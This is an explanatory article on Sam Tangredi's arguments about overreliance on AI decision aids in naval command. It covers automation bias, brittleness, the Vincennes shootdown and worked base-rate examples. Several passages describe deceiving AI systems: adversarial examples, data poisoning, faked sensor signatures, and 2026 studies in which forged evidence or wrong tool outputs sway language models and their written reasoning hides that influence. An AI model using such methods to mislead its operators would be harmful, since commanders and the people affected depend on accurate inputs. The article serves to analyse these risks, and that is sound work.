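# Sam J. Tangredi on the risks of overreliance on AI in naval command decisions

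## Tangredi, naval decision aids and the book AI at War

Sam J. Tangredi is a retired US Navy captain who teaches at the US Naval War College and writes on naval strategy and artificial intelligence (AI) in war at sea. His work on AI starts from the problem that commanders at sea receive more information than anyone can read, and navies want software to sort it. Tangredi thinks commanders need such software but that it can badly mislead them. In *Sun Tzu Versus AI* (2021), he warned that false data can mislead a commander's AI. A month later, in *Algorithms of Armageddon* (2021), he and George Galdorisi, another retired Navy captain, argued for AI that helps commanders decide but leaves the decision to them.

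Tangredi came to the subject as a sailor and planner, not an engineer. He graduated from the Naval Academy in 1978 and received a doctorate in international relations in 1989, according to his official biography, the U.S. Naval War College's *Sam J. Tangredi*. He was a surface warfare officer, and TechConnect World's *Sam Tangredi* adds that he commanded the amphibious ship USS Harpers Ferry and headed the strategy and concepts branch of the Navy Staff. He joined the college in 2016 and took charge of its Institute for Future Warfare Studies the next year. In March 2019, he became the first holder of the chair announced in the college's *US Naval War College establishes Leidos Chair of Future Warfare Studies*. Leidos, the technology company that supports the chair, sells to the US military, which is relevant because the chair's holder assesses future weapons.

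The college now lists Tangredi as a professor in its Cyber and Innovation Policy Institute. He also edits the college's quarterly journal, the Naval War College Review, and appears as editor in chief in *Volume 78, Number 2* (2025) and *Volume 79, Number 4* (2026), the autumn issue. His writing on technology extends beyond AI to the Navy's cyber forces, the subject of *A Divorce Between the Navy and Cyber Command Would Be Dangerous* (Demchak, Poznansky and Tangredi, 2023).

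### One radar contact

An invented case illustrates most of what Tangredi and his colleagues argue about. A destroyer is passing through a strait during a crisis when its radar picks up an aircraft 40 nautical miles away, flying straight at the ship at 450 knots. At that speed, 7.5 nautical miles a minute, the aircraft will be overhead in five minutes and twenty seconds. If it carries a missile with a range of 15 nautical miles, the captain has three minutes and twenty seconds before the aircraft can fire.

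The sensor data doesn't show whether the aircraft is hostile. Radar gives its range, bearing, height and speed. The ship sends an electronic query that friendly and civilian aircraft normally answer automatically, but gets no reply. The radio operator calls on the distress frequency and hears nothing. An attacker would behave like this, but so would an airliner with a broken transponder and a crew busy with something else.

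A decision aid is software that sorts information or suggests options for a person who makes the decision. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, call such tools decision support systems and trace commanders' interest in them to the need to combine a lot of information quickly when lives depend on the result. On the destroyer, the aid might compare the contact with airline timetables and earlier flights, label it "probably hostile", and rank the captain's options: call again, turn the ship, jam the aircraft's radar, fire. The work it takes over can be junior or very senior. The Naval Review's *AI at War* (2021), a review of the book Tangredi edited, gives a range from the junior sailor who decides to start tracking a radar echo to the air warfare officer who weighs sensors, intelligence, weapons and the rules of engagement for a whole force.

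How far a captain can trust a "hostile" label depends on the proportion of nearby aircraft that are hostile, which the aid may not have as an input. Suppose the aid flags 95 of every 100 hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 harmless ones. In a busy strait in peacetime, perhaps one aircraft in a hundred is hostile. Out of 10,000 aircraft, the aid then raises 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 16 percent of its alarms are real. In open war, with one aircraft in four hostile, the share rises to about 86 percent. The label on the screen is the same in both cases, so either the captain has to allow for the difference or someone has to have entered it into the aid beforehand.

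Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. Suppose a decision aid labels an aircraft "probably hostile", and the label stays on the screen after the pilot finally answers the radio, through static, with a civilian flight number. An officer who has seen the aid get it right all month may well discount the pilot's answer. The military takes the problem seriously enough that *Human Machine War*, an Air University Press collection edited by Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, opens with a chapter by Lauren Kahn on combating it.

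Brittleness, unlike automation bias, is a fault in the system rather than the user. A brittle system tends to fail sharply when conditions differ from those its makers built or trained it for. Laird (2021), in *The Next Revolution in Military Affairs?*, quotes an Australian study by Peter Layton, who calls current AI brittle because it works only in the context of its training and cannot carry knowledge from one task to another. In the Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre says that systems that outperform people in some settings can "fail catastrophically in others". An aid that learned from traffic over the open ocean may do well for months and then go wrong in a strait full of helicopters and small drones. By then the crew is used to believing it, so brittleness and automation bias do more harm together than separately.

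An attacker may also try to fool the ship. Military deception means giving an enemy false or misleading information so that it makes bad decisions. The attacker might copy an airliner's transponder signal, or fly a cheap drone so that it looks like a bomber and draws the destroyer's missiles.

The usual argument against taking longer to decide comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop) that each side tries to complete faster than the other. A destroyer's crew, for example, observes a blip, orients by working out what it probably is, decides, and acts. Garbee (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Artificial Intelligence*, found the loop to be a common theme of Tangredi's book, with contributors looking for ways to automate parts of "observe" and "decide". That summary leaves out orienting,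 the step at which a wrong label causes harm. Johnson (2022), writing on the automation of the same loop, separates prediction, which machines do when they analyse data, from judgment, which belongs to the people who decide, but expects the line between them to blur. For example, "probably hostile" is a prediction, but it can sound very much like an instruction to a tired officer.

Writers on military AI also distinguish systems by where they leave the person:

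- **Human in the loop:** the machine stops and waits for a person's input before it continues. No missile leaves the destroyer until an officer gives the order.
- **Human on the loop:** the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The missile goes unless somebody stops it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the machine acts by itself and no person can intervene.

A decision aid, as defined here, keeps a human in the loop. This guarantees only that the human provides an input, which an officer can do by approving every suggestion within two seconds.

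The captain is responsible for the result even when a decision aid helped. If the captain fires and the missile hits an airliner, investigators will ask why, and citing the aid's advice will be a weak defence. But sailors may die if the captain waits and the aircraft is hostile.

### The 2019 conference

Responsibility for such decisions was one of the main subjects of "Beyond the Hype: Artificial Intelligence in Naval and Joint Operations", a conference that Tangredi coordinated at the U.S. Naval War College on October 24 and 25, 2019. The college's account omits the year, but it was almost certainly 2019, because the Leidos Chair had just been created and the book was due the following year.

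Tangredi told the audience that people get excited about a new technology well before it is ready, and he made fun of articles in professional journals declaring that whoever has AI will rule the world. He thought the Defense Department was starting to realise "that this might not be so easy". He believed AI held great promise but still needed a lot of hard work before it produced anything a sailor could use.

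Lieutenant Commander Connor McLemore, a naval flight officer who had taught operations research, asked who would be accountable for what AI systems do. His likely answer was that someone who understands the system will have to stay in the loop. But he acknowledged that a navy that slows or simplifies its systems so that people can understand them may lose to an opponent that does not. He therefore raised the possibility of using "unrestrained AI", automation that decides faster than a human can follow in real time, in some situations.

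In the terms above, that is a human on the loop at best. Someone may be able to stop the machine, but a person who cannot follow what it is doing has little basis for deciding to stop it. McLemore had in mind moments when a battle is going badly and the crew has lost track of it. Speed matters most then, but nobody aboard could notice if the machine had misjudged the situation. His argument gives a reason for accepting that risk when the alternative is near-certain defeat, but much less reason in a tense strait in peacetime, where a false alarm could start a war.

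William Glenney, a research professor at the college, doubted that AI could help much at higher levels of command. He had looked into whether a computer could learn to apply the strategic ideas of Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American theorist of sea power, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to put "Mahan in a box". He said aids such as photo recognition might help win a battle but would not be enough to help a commander win the campaign or the war.

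Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, gave the closing address. He worried that military leaders were becoming "enthralled by the technology and technologists", but he still wanted the Pentagon to move faster against China. He favoured directing the effort centrally, perhaps through a bureau of autonomy, because he thought decentralised innovation would never bring urgent change on a large scale.

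### AI at War

Several of the speakers were writing for *AI at War*, the book Tangredi was then preparing with Galdorisi. The Naval Institute Press published it in April 2021, with contributions from more than thirty experts. The editors treat the US Navy and Marine Corps as a case study for the armed forces in general. In their joint introduction, they acknowledge that AI could be the most beneficial technology of the century and call it "undoubtedly the most hyped" of the past two decades, according to the *National Defense* review "AI at War" (vLex copy).

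Tangredi's own chapter deals more with states than with ships. According to Garbee, it explores how an authoritarian state could use AI and machine learning (software that finds patterns in data) to centralise command of its armed forces and to spot dissent among civilians before it grows into a challenge. This risk differs from automation bias and brittleness because it arises when the AI works. A government that distrusts its officers could have the destroyer's radar picture sent to a distant headquarters, where people would still make the decision about the contact, and use the same data to monitor the captain.

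It is harder to say how far any state has used AI to centralise command. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *Book Review* repeats the book's claim that China is most likely using AI to monitor the political loyalty of junior officers, and "most likely" fits the strength of the evidence. Centralising also carries military risks. The Naval Review's critic warned that forces too reliant on centralised AI could suffer defeat "at digital speed". Very similar software could also support decentralised command. By Laird's account, the US Navy was moving in that direction in 2021, building its Second Fleet around mission command, in which a senior officer sets the aim and leaves subordinates to choose the means.

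Other contributors deal more directly with the captain's problem, and they do not all agree. McLemore and Charles Clark, also a lieutenant commander, argue that completely trustworthy AI may be unattainable and that imperfect AI endangers its users as well as their opponents. Michael O'Gara is more hopeful. He thinks AI could provide quicker and more accurate threat assessments to support the commander's decision in the fires cycle, the steps by which a force picks and attacks targets. Laird liked the chapter but objected that speed is only part of the problem, because the hard question in a crisis is which target to choose, and when the opponent has nuclear weapons, choosing also means guessing how its leaders will interpret the attack.

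Nina Kollars, a professor at the college, wants AI that sailors can adapt in the middle of a fight. She fears that under a closed system run from the top, the fleet would lose the fixes its lower ranks improvise in wartime. Her view is in tension with Work's call for a central bureau. Both could be right if the bureau paid for the tools and left crews free to alter them, but a navy will be reluctant to let sailors rewrite targeting software it has just certified.

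Glenney returned to Mahan in a chapter with Adam Aycock. They drew more than a dozen observations from the games in which AI had beaten people, including chess, Go and poker, and concluded that those victories did not carry over to war, because in war the enemy hides the data and either side can change the rules. Feedback is also slow and scarce, cause and effect are hard to connect, and even success is difficult to define. They found many narrow products that help with tactical tasks, but no sign that these products together help a fleet commander. They recommended building systems for that level of command instead of thinking about commercial games.

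Aycock and Glenney's survey of products is now partly out of date. In the 2026 war on Iran, the US military used AI tools to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Those tasks are much closer to a fleet commander's work than photo recognition is. The reasons Aycock and Glenney gave have held up better because they concern war rather than the limits of any particular program. For example, an enemy can hide data from a strong system as well as from a weak one.

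Frank Hoffman, a research fellow at the National Defense University, wrote the fullest assessment of the book. In *AI at War*, a review for Joint Force Quarterly, Hoffman (2022) called it the most important book on the subject since Scharre's *Army of None*. He found that it clearly explains the barriers to using AI in naval warfare but offers no roadmap, and he saw danger both in rushing and in falling behind. He singled out three chapters, one by Kollars, one by Aycock and Glenney, and one in which Scharre attacks the Navy for making its new carrier drone only a refueller. He thought, however, that Kollars may underrate how creative AI programs could become.

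Informed readers found the book sensible, but their praise cannot show that its warnings are correct. Garbee noticed that the contributors "rarely draw concrete conclusions" and leave many points for later research. The Naval Review's critic did find a consistent theme in decision aids that reduce commanders' data overload and help them choose a course of action sooner. The reviewer also noted the book's regular reminders that these aids must not distract the commander when the enemy is jamming, hacking or practising deception.

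## May 2021: how false data can mislead a commander's AI

A month after *AI at War* appeared, Tangredi published an essay on military deception, which the book had treated as one hazard among several. "Sun Tzu Versus AI" ran in the May 2021 issue of *Proceedings*, the U.S. Naval Institute's monthly magazine, and won the institute's General Prize. TechConnect World dates the prize to 2021, while the Naval Institute's *Selected Submissions* lists Tangredi as first-prize winner of the 2020 contest. He probably entered the essay in 2020, before it was printed in 2021.

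### The argument of the essay

Tangredi (2021) begins by comparing the Pentagon's enthusiasm for AI to Admiral Ernest King's remark in World War II that he didn't know what "logistics" was but wanted some of it. He doesn't oppose buying AI, since US forces collect more data than they can sort. But he calls AI "a data spotlight in a world full of mirrors" and worries that the belief that it transforms war distracts officials from asking whether the information is true.

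Tangredi's argument rests on a line often credited to the Chinese strategist Sun Tzu, that all war is based on deception. He considers deception the character of war and thinks AI cannot change that. But the developers of much commercial AI did not consider deliberate deception. He writes that AI-assisted marketing would collapse if customers deliberately misled suppliers about what they might buy, and that a supply chain would fail if the companies in it lied about their parts. To function, commercial AI "must assume that it is not being deceived". Several defense secretaries nevertheless counted on commercial AI as the basis for military decision aids.

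Tangredi suggests that readers try a deception at home. Someone who has never played tennis logs in to a shopping site and clicks on racquets, balls and tennis clothes. The site's marketing algorithm soon adjusts the shopper's profile, as do the algorithms of companies that buy its data, and the shopper starts to see advertisements for tennis gear. The site's algorithm is working properly and has made the usual inference from real clicks, but no sensor has detected whether the shopper plays tennis.

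Tangredi writes that without sensors to validate its information, AI's recommendations are "no better than human speculation". He describes AI as a set of statistical programs that compare incoming information with a large body of training data until they find an approximate fit. A false input therefore gives a false result, however good the program is. For this reason, he argues that the Pentagon should spend at least as much on sensors as on AI. He thinks China's government understands this, since it was building a network of at least one state surveillance camera for every ten people. He also disputes Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world, and expects the advantage between otherwise equal powers to go to the one with the most accurate data.

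Tangredi blames the Pentagon's neglect of deception on thirty years of weaker opponents. During the Cold War, US and Soviet forces hid from and hunted each other with almost equal skill, and American analysts argued constantly about how much the Soviets were faking. From 1991 on, the United States fought Saddam Hussein's Iraq, the Taliban, Slobodan Milošević's Serbia and Muammar Qaddafi's Libya, none of which could deceive its networks of sensors. Some military leaders suggested they had lifted the fog of war. He warns that China and Russia can deceive on a far larger scale, match the United States in developing AI and know its weaknesses. In a conflict with either, more of the data US forces collect will be false.

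He therefore wants the Pentagon to ask three questions before it pays for any AI system:

- Will the data that the system depends on be available in a contested environment?
- Will the system give reasonable help with decisions if its data are incomplete or partly inaccurate?
- Can its designers make it anticipate and identify deception in the data?

Developers of civilian AI, he says, had none of these questions in mind. He came back to incomplete data in later remarks.

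### A worked example

The destroyer's radar contacts can show how much harm false data does. The figures are illustrative, not Tangredi's. As before, 100 of the 10,000 contacts in the peacetime strait are hostile. The sensor, like the earlier decision aid, flags 95 percent of hostile contacts and 5 percent of neutral ones. Without deception, 16 percent of flagged contacts are hostile.

Now suppose an enemy makes 10 percent of the neutral contacts, or 990, trigger the flag every time, perhaps with transmitters that imitate a bomber's radar. The other 8,910 neutral contacts still trigger it at the old rate of 5 percent, which adds about 446 false flags for a total of about 1,436. Only 95 of the roughly 1,531 flagged contacts, or 6 percent, are hostile.

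The ship then checks every flagged contact with a second sensor that is equally accurate, independent of the first and immune to the trick. This sensor flags about 90 of the 95 hostile contacts (95 percent) and about 72 of the 1,436 neutral ones (5 percent). Of the roughly 162 contacts that both sensors flag, 56 percent are hostile.

| Situation | Hostile contacts flagged | Neutral contacts flagged | Share of flagged contacts that are hostile |
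|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, no deception | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| One sensor, deception | 95 | 1,436 | 6% |
| Two sensors, deception fools one | 90 | 72 | 56% |
| Two sensors, deception fools both | 90 | 1,012 | 8% |

In the bottom row, the same trick works on both sensors. All 990 doctored contacts pass the extra check, along with about 22 ordinary errors, so the added sensor helps very little. Tangredi's budget rule therefore helps here only if the new sensor fails in different ways from the old one. Requiring two flags also makes the ship miss about 10 of the 100 hostile contacts instead of 5.

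An enemy can also make hostile aircraft look harmless. If half of the hostile contacts never trigger the first sensor, about 1 in 180 unflagged contacts is hostile, instead of 1 in 1,900. A crew would have trouble noticing that change before an attack.

### Businesses that expect deception

Tangredi's claim about commercial AI is too broad. Banks built fraud detection and email companies built spam filters to catch people who lie and who change their methods once the software can detect them. His wording also shifts between "much of the AI used in the corporate world" and commercial AI in general. The narrower claim is easier to defend, and it fits the tennis shopper, since a retailer loses almost nothing by advertising racquets to the wrong person and has little reason to check.

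Spam filters get far more practice than a navy's AI can, because they process enormous numbers of messages and users correct their mistakes every day. An enemy with a good trick will save it for the war. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, recalls a similar objection that computer scientist David Parnas raised in 1985 against the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for automated missile defence. Its software would have had to tell missiles from decoys whose characteristics nobody knew in advance, and nobody could have tested it under realistic conditions. The Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* points out, though, that operators can in principle verify a machine's identification of an enemy vehicle and retrain the model if it was wrong. This is easy on a training range but much harder when the vehicle is behind enemy lines.

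Military researchers were already studying how to deceive AI when Tangredi wrote. In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a Marine Corps master's thesis from the same month, Strom (2021) compared two methods. The first, an adversarial example, is an input that an attacker has altered so that a trained system mislabels it. The second, data poisoning, corrupts the data from which a system learns, so the error is in place before the battle starts. Strom tried both against simple algorithms with simulated data and concluded that the United States should invest in deceiving enemy AI as well as in making its own more robust.

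The tennis shopper sends the algorithm ordinary clicks, so neither method quite describes this case. Tangredi makes a similar distinction in an endnote about a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to protect machine learning from imperceptible changes to its inputs. He says this differs from countering large-scale deception in combat. The two problems do differ, because if a cheap drone gives off a bomber's radar echo, the radar measures the echo correctly and there is no tampering for the software to find.

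### Whether more sensors would help

China's military now trains for much the same contest that Tangredi predicted. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how troops learn to change the way vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed an opponent junk or poisoned data, and to swamp its computers with noise. Their leaders also drill them to spot when their own side's machines are wrong. This is evidence only of training, and the tricks may or may not work on US systems. Troops who practise against all three kinds of sensor are working toward what the bottom row of the table describes.

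About a year and a half before Tangredi's essay, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued in *Military Deception* that AI helps the side that hides more than the side that searches. The hider can design fakes using complete data about its own forces, while the searcher has to build tracking software from data that are noisy, incomplete and possibly false. Geist and Blumenthal think militaries could fake the sensor signatures of important targets with a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to spot them, and each improves against the other. They also imagine arranging decoys and false signals so that neither people nor machines can make sense of the scene, and they call an automated planner for such deceptions a "fog of war machine".

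Their argument raises a problem for Tangredi's remedy. When many sensors watch many targets, software has to work out which radar echoes, photographs and radio signals belong to the same object. It relies on approximations that sometimes give wrong answers, and an enemy who understands them may be able to exploit them even when every sensor works. Tangredi doesn't discuss this. He criticises the Pentagon for having thought, after 1991, that more sensors would eliminate deception, but he also recommends spending more on them. The two positions are compatible if he means sensors that can check one another. His remark about validating information suggests he does, but he never says so explicitly.

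Geist and Blumenthal were making a prediction, and they admit that deception has seldom dominated war. Commanders have been reluctant to divert troops and equipment to it, and a trick the enemy sees through is worse than useless. More recent evidence is mixed. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) draws on the war in Ukraine and finds that the spread of sensors has made deception harder. But Singer (2025), in *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn’t Ready*, gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, in which the Ukrainians hid small drones in tractor-trailers and blew up a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft.

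A camera pointed at those trailers would have shown what they were. But accurate data can still mislead a commander who misjudges what the enemy intends, as the Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* argues from Hannibal's defeat of the Romans at Cannae. The Romans could see nearly all of his army but misread what it was doing. Similarly, the destroyer's radar can't show what a pilot intends.

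### Whether better reasoning would help

Tangredi described AI as statistical matching before ChatGPT was released. Current language models can reason through a problem in writing, compare reports and point out contradictions, so they might expose false data that older software would have processed without flagging.

Experiments reported in *When Tools Lie* (2026) give this hope a little support. Two Anthropic models solved mathematical problems with a software tool that sometimes returned a plausible wrong result. Both got every graded problem right when the tool returned correct results. When it returned wrong ones, the smaller model, Haiku, got 72.4 percent right and the larger one, Sonnet, got 81.5 percent. Each faced fewer than thirty corrupted trials, so the gap could be due to chance. Both still reached the right answer most of the time, but mathematics is a favourable case because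 a model can catch the tool's error by redoing the calculation. It cannot check that way whether an aircraft is an airliner.

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to false evidence that they can't easily refute. They had GPT-4.1 invent evidence for false news stories, look for conflicts with well-known facts and rewrite the evidence to remove them. Seven models then rated each story from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). On the subtlest stories, GPT-5's average rating fell from 1.94 without evidence to 1.72 with unrevised first drafts, but rose to 3.91 with evidence rewritten three times. Across all the models, the rewritten evidence raised ratings by an average of 93 percent.

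Wan and colleagues tested only one model, Qwen-turbo, both with and without reasoning. It did worse with reasoning, rating the subtlest stories 4.05 rather than 3.36. They attribute this to reasoning models elaborating on the premises they receive and favouring a coherent account over a check against outside facts. The forgeries also led GPT-5 to change 29 percent of its suggestions, often from cautious to riskier ones. On the destroyer, the equivalent would be an aid that switches from recommending another radio call to recommending firing.

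*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports slightly better results for reasoning, which raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percent on average. But models with reasoning still failed to challenge 37 to 70 percent of false claims when the question strongly presupposed them. An officer who asks "how should we engage this bomber?" likewise takes for granted that the report of a bomber is true.

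Detecting a falsehood and finding the truth are also partly separate skills. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78 percent of false premises but answered only 46 percent of the misleading questions correctly. GPT-5 detected 36 percent and answered 19 percent correctly. The detection rate matters more for Tangredi's question about identifying deception, because an aid that warns the captain that the data look wrong is useful even if it can't identify the aircraft.

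A model's written explanation may not show the captain what influenced it. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that stating a wrong answer swayed models' medical reasoning more than fabricated evidence did, and that models disclosed this influence least. If one system passes the label "hostile" to another without the data behind it, the explanation on the captain's screen may not show how much depended on that label. Withdrawing the label later may not undo the harm. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) cites earlier work in which explicit instructions to correct a falsehood succeeded less than half the time, and notes that people also keep reasoning from false reports after accepting a correction.

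Wan and colleagues tried to remedy this by having another model read the evidence first and attach a warning about its possible purpose. With warnings from GPT-4.1, GPT-5's rating of the subtlest stories fell from 3.91 to 2.81, still well above the original 1.94. But GPT-4.1 had also forged the evidence, and a navy can't expect to have the model its enemy uses to forge evidence. Warnings from GPT-4.1 reduced ratings by 31.8 percent on average, while those from an unrelated model, Qwen2.5-72B, reduced them by only 11 percent.

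These experiments used mathematics and civilian text, and newer models have overtaken most of those tested, so the percentages are little guide to how AI would perform on a warship in late 2026. But the underlying difficulty applies to any model, because reasoning can expose false inputs only when they contradict one another or something already known. If an enemy makes them all consistent, only new information from outside can help. A navy could test a system for this weakness before buying it. It could copy the design of *DRNOISE* (2026), which sets 100 research tasks in which one plausible document directly states a wrong answer, while two indirect lines of evidence support the right one.

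### Lindsay's argument about institutions

Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer who teaches at Georgia Tech, also thinks commercial success is a poor guide to AI in war, but he begins with economics. Lindsay argues that by making prediction cheap, AI raises the value of the good data and human judgment that prediction depends on. People must judge what to predict and what to do about it. In peacetime commerce, stable institutions supply both the data and the judgment. Companies share technical standards, keep records and submit to the law. War disrupts these conditions because enemies lie, each war differs from the last and people on the same side disagree about its aims. Enemies then have an incentive to poison the data. They can also move the fighting to places and methods the AI wasn't trained for, where it will prove brittle.

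Lindsay's argument goes further than Tangredi's, most of which would no longer apply if sensors were perfect. By Lindsay's reasoning, a captain who knew for certain that the aircraft was hostile would still have to judge whether shooting it down was worth a wider war.

Some of Lindsay's argument is out of date. He wrote that machine learning handles long chains of reasoning badly, but current models reason at length. He also expected the most promising uses to be in logistics and administration rather than combat. Georgia Tech reports that the US military has since used Anthropic's Claude with Palantir's Maven system for real-time targeting in Iran and Venezuela. Lindsay could reply that targeting staffs follow standard procedures, the condition under which he expected automation to work. Iran and Venezuela are also probably less able than China to deceive American sensors, so these campaigns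 don't settle what would happen against the kind of opponent Tangredi had in mind.

The Pentagon has come to depend more on commercial AI than it did when Tangredi wrote. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on classified networks. According to War on the Rocks, the department's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release and lets a board waive testing requirements that are not in statute. To answer Tangredi's three questions about a new model, testers would need realistic sensor data, people to play a clever enemy and time to retest after each fix. A month is very short for that unless the military has already built tests it can run on each new model.

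## June 2021: decision aids that leave the decision to the commander

Tangredi's essay on deception gives commanders reasons to distrust AI, but a month later he and Galdorisi urged the Navy to give commanders more AI. In "Algorithms of Armageddon" (also the title of their 2024 book), they argue that combat often moves too fast for people to make the right decision. Captains of the Navy's first frigates often had hours or days to make a critical choice, while captains today may have minutes or seconds.

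Galdorisi and Tangredi borrow a point from Admiral John Richardson, who headed the Navy in 2017. Richardson said the Navy had invested heavily in the "observe" and "act" steps of Boyd's OODA loop but until recently could do little about "orient" and "decide". Galdorisi and Tangredi want AI to help with these last two steps by filtering data and setting out options with the pros and cons of each, but they write that it "should not" make the decision.

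The Navy has wanted such aids since at least the 1980s, when the Office of Naval Research began a programme on decision-making under stress. The programme led to prototype displays from what is now the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific. Galdorisi works there, so he has a professional interest in the remedy. The paper calls the early results promising but gives no figures.

### A drone that scouts for the fleet

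The paper's main example is the MQ-4C Triton, an unmanned surveillance aircraft that can fly for thirty hours. The commander of a carrier strike group sends a Triton ahead while considering whether to enter contested water, such as the South China Sea. At present, an operator has to watch hours of its video, most of which shows empty ocean.

With AI, the Triton would send video only when it found a ship. A vessel would get only passing attention if it kept to a shipping lane, had filed a journey plan and broadcast its identity on the system merchant ships use. The software would alert the operator if a vessel suddenly left the lane or sent no identity signal.

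The Triton also has to report without revealing where the fleet is. Before launch, the commander sets an acceptable risk of interception. In flight, the software compares the available radio paths and picks the safest. If that path is still too risky, the drone flies back until it can use a short-range, line-of-sight radio. Aboard the flagship, another aid lists the options: go on, wait, retreat, scout elsewhere or call for help.

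The commander therefore makes the large decisions before launch and after the report, while the software makes many small ones in between. The commander can't consider a ship that the filter has dismissed. A hostile vessel that filed a plan and broadcast a merchant ship's identity would pass as ordinary, the kind of deception Tangredi had just warned about. Operators could guard against this by regularly inspecting a random sample of the dismissed ships, but Galdorisi and Tangredi don't propose it.

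They set a higher standard for weapons. Before an unmanned aircraft fires, they want an operator in the loop who has seen the arguments for and against. For a drone following a suspected terrorist, the aid should show how certain the identification is and whether it rests on face, voice, behaviour or companions. It should also estimate who else might be hurt and the likely consequences of waiting. Showing the basis for the confidence figure is especially useful because an officer can then notice when several apparent confirmations come from one source.

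### Responsibility for the result

Galdorisi and Tangredi write that someone may hand decisions to a machine but "cannot escape responsibility for the resulting actions". They are thinking mainly of operators of highly autonomous systems, who often ask what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Galdorisi and Tangredi find it hard to see how operators who have to ask these questions can fulfil their responsibility. The same problem affects a captain, who is usually further from the machine than the operator.

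They don't say how much understanding is enough. Captains are already responsible for radars and sailors they don't fully understand, and they manage because they know roughly when each is likely to go wrong. The same standard would be reasonable for a decision aid, and easier to meet than one requiring a full explanation of every output.

Holding commanders responsible could also make them defer to AI more. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, points out in a Modern War Institute article that a commander who trusts personal judgment and gets it wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the AI can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. A navy that wants captains to question their decision aids would have to protect those who overrule an aid for good reasons and turn out to be wrong.

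### USS Vincennes, 1988

To show the need for better aids, Galdorisi and Tangredi list military accidents from the Iraqi attack on USS Stark in 1987 to two destroyer collisions in 2017. They acknowledge that the accidents had several causes, but say that in every case available data that might have prevented the accident did not reach the decision maker in time and in usable form. It is easy to identify that data in hindsight. A list of failures also can't show how often the same aid would have made a good decision worse.

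The deadliest case on the list, and one of the best documented, is the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 on July 3, 1988. The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Investigators reconstructed those minutes from the recordings of Aegis, the ship's combat system, for the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

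The ship detected the aircraft at 47 nautical miles. Within about three minutes, an operator received an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The code appeared briefly and did not return. The airliner was sending a civilian code, the only one the main radar system recorded for it. The operator had aimed the query at the airport and had to move it by hand to follow the flight, so the stray signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

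The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. When it was 20 miles away, Captain Will Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. Inside 15 miles, a sailor reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Three others backed his report, though perhaps not independently, and the captain's air warfare adviser passed it on without checking the screen in front of him. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

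The crew misread correct altitude data. Medical experts suggested this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening reject whatever doesn't fit. It is less clear whether the crew also misread correct data about the aircraft's identity. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew failed to recognise this. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. His account is more reliable because it rests on the technical analysis. Aegis had a civilian code, which an attacker could also have used, and a rising altitude, but it had not labelled the aircraft an airliner.

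Galdorisi and Tangredi are right that the display was poor. The large screens Rogers relied on could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended that the Navy consider adding an indicator to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised display changes and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

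But the correct altitude might not have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted it would have been decisive, because even a climbing aircraft could attack from that range, and this one was still flying toward the ship without answering. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Both men were judging forces under their own command or close to it, and both defended the captain's decision.

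A better aid would have put the altitude trend beside the label "F-14" and shown that the label rested on one unrepeated signal. It could also have warned the adviser that the spoken reports contradicted the radar. Flight 655 left 27 minutes late and flew three or four miles from the centre of its airway, though well inside it. A cruder aid that compared contacts with airline timetables, like the one on the invented destroyer, might have made matters worse by counting the delay as evidence of an attack.

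Afterward, Crist gave the air warfare adviser a letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it and Carlucci agreed. Crowe reasoned that nobody can double-check every report in battle and that captains must rely on their teams. The same reasoning would excuse a captain who relied on an AI, so a navy could decline to enforce Galdorisi and Tangredi's principle even if it is correct.

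### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

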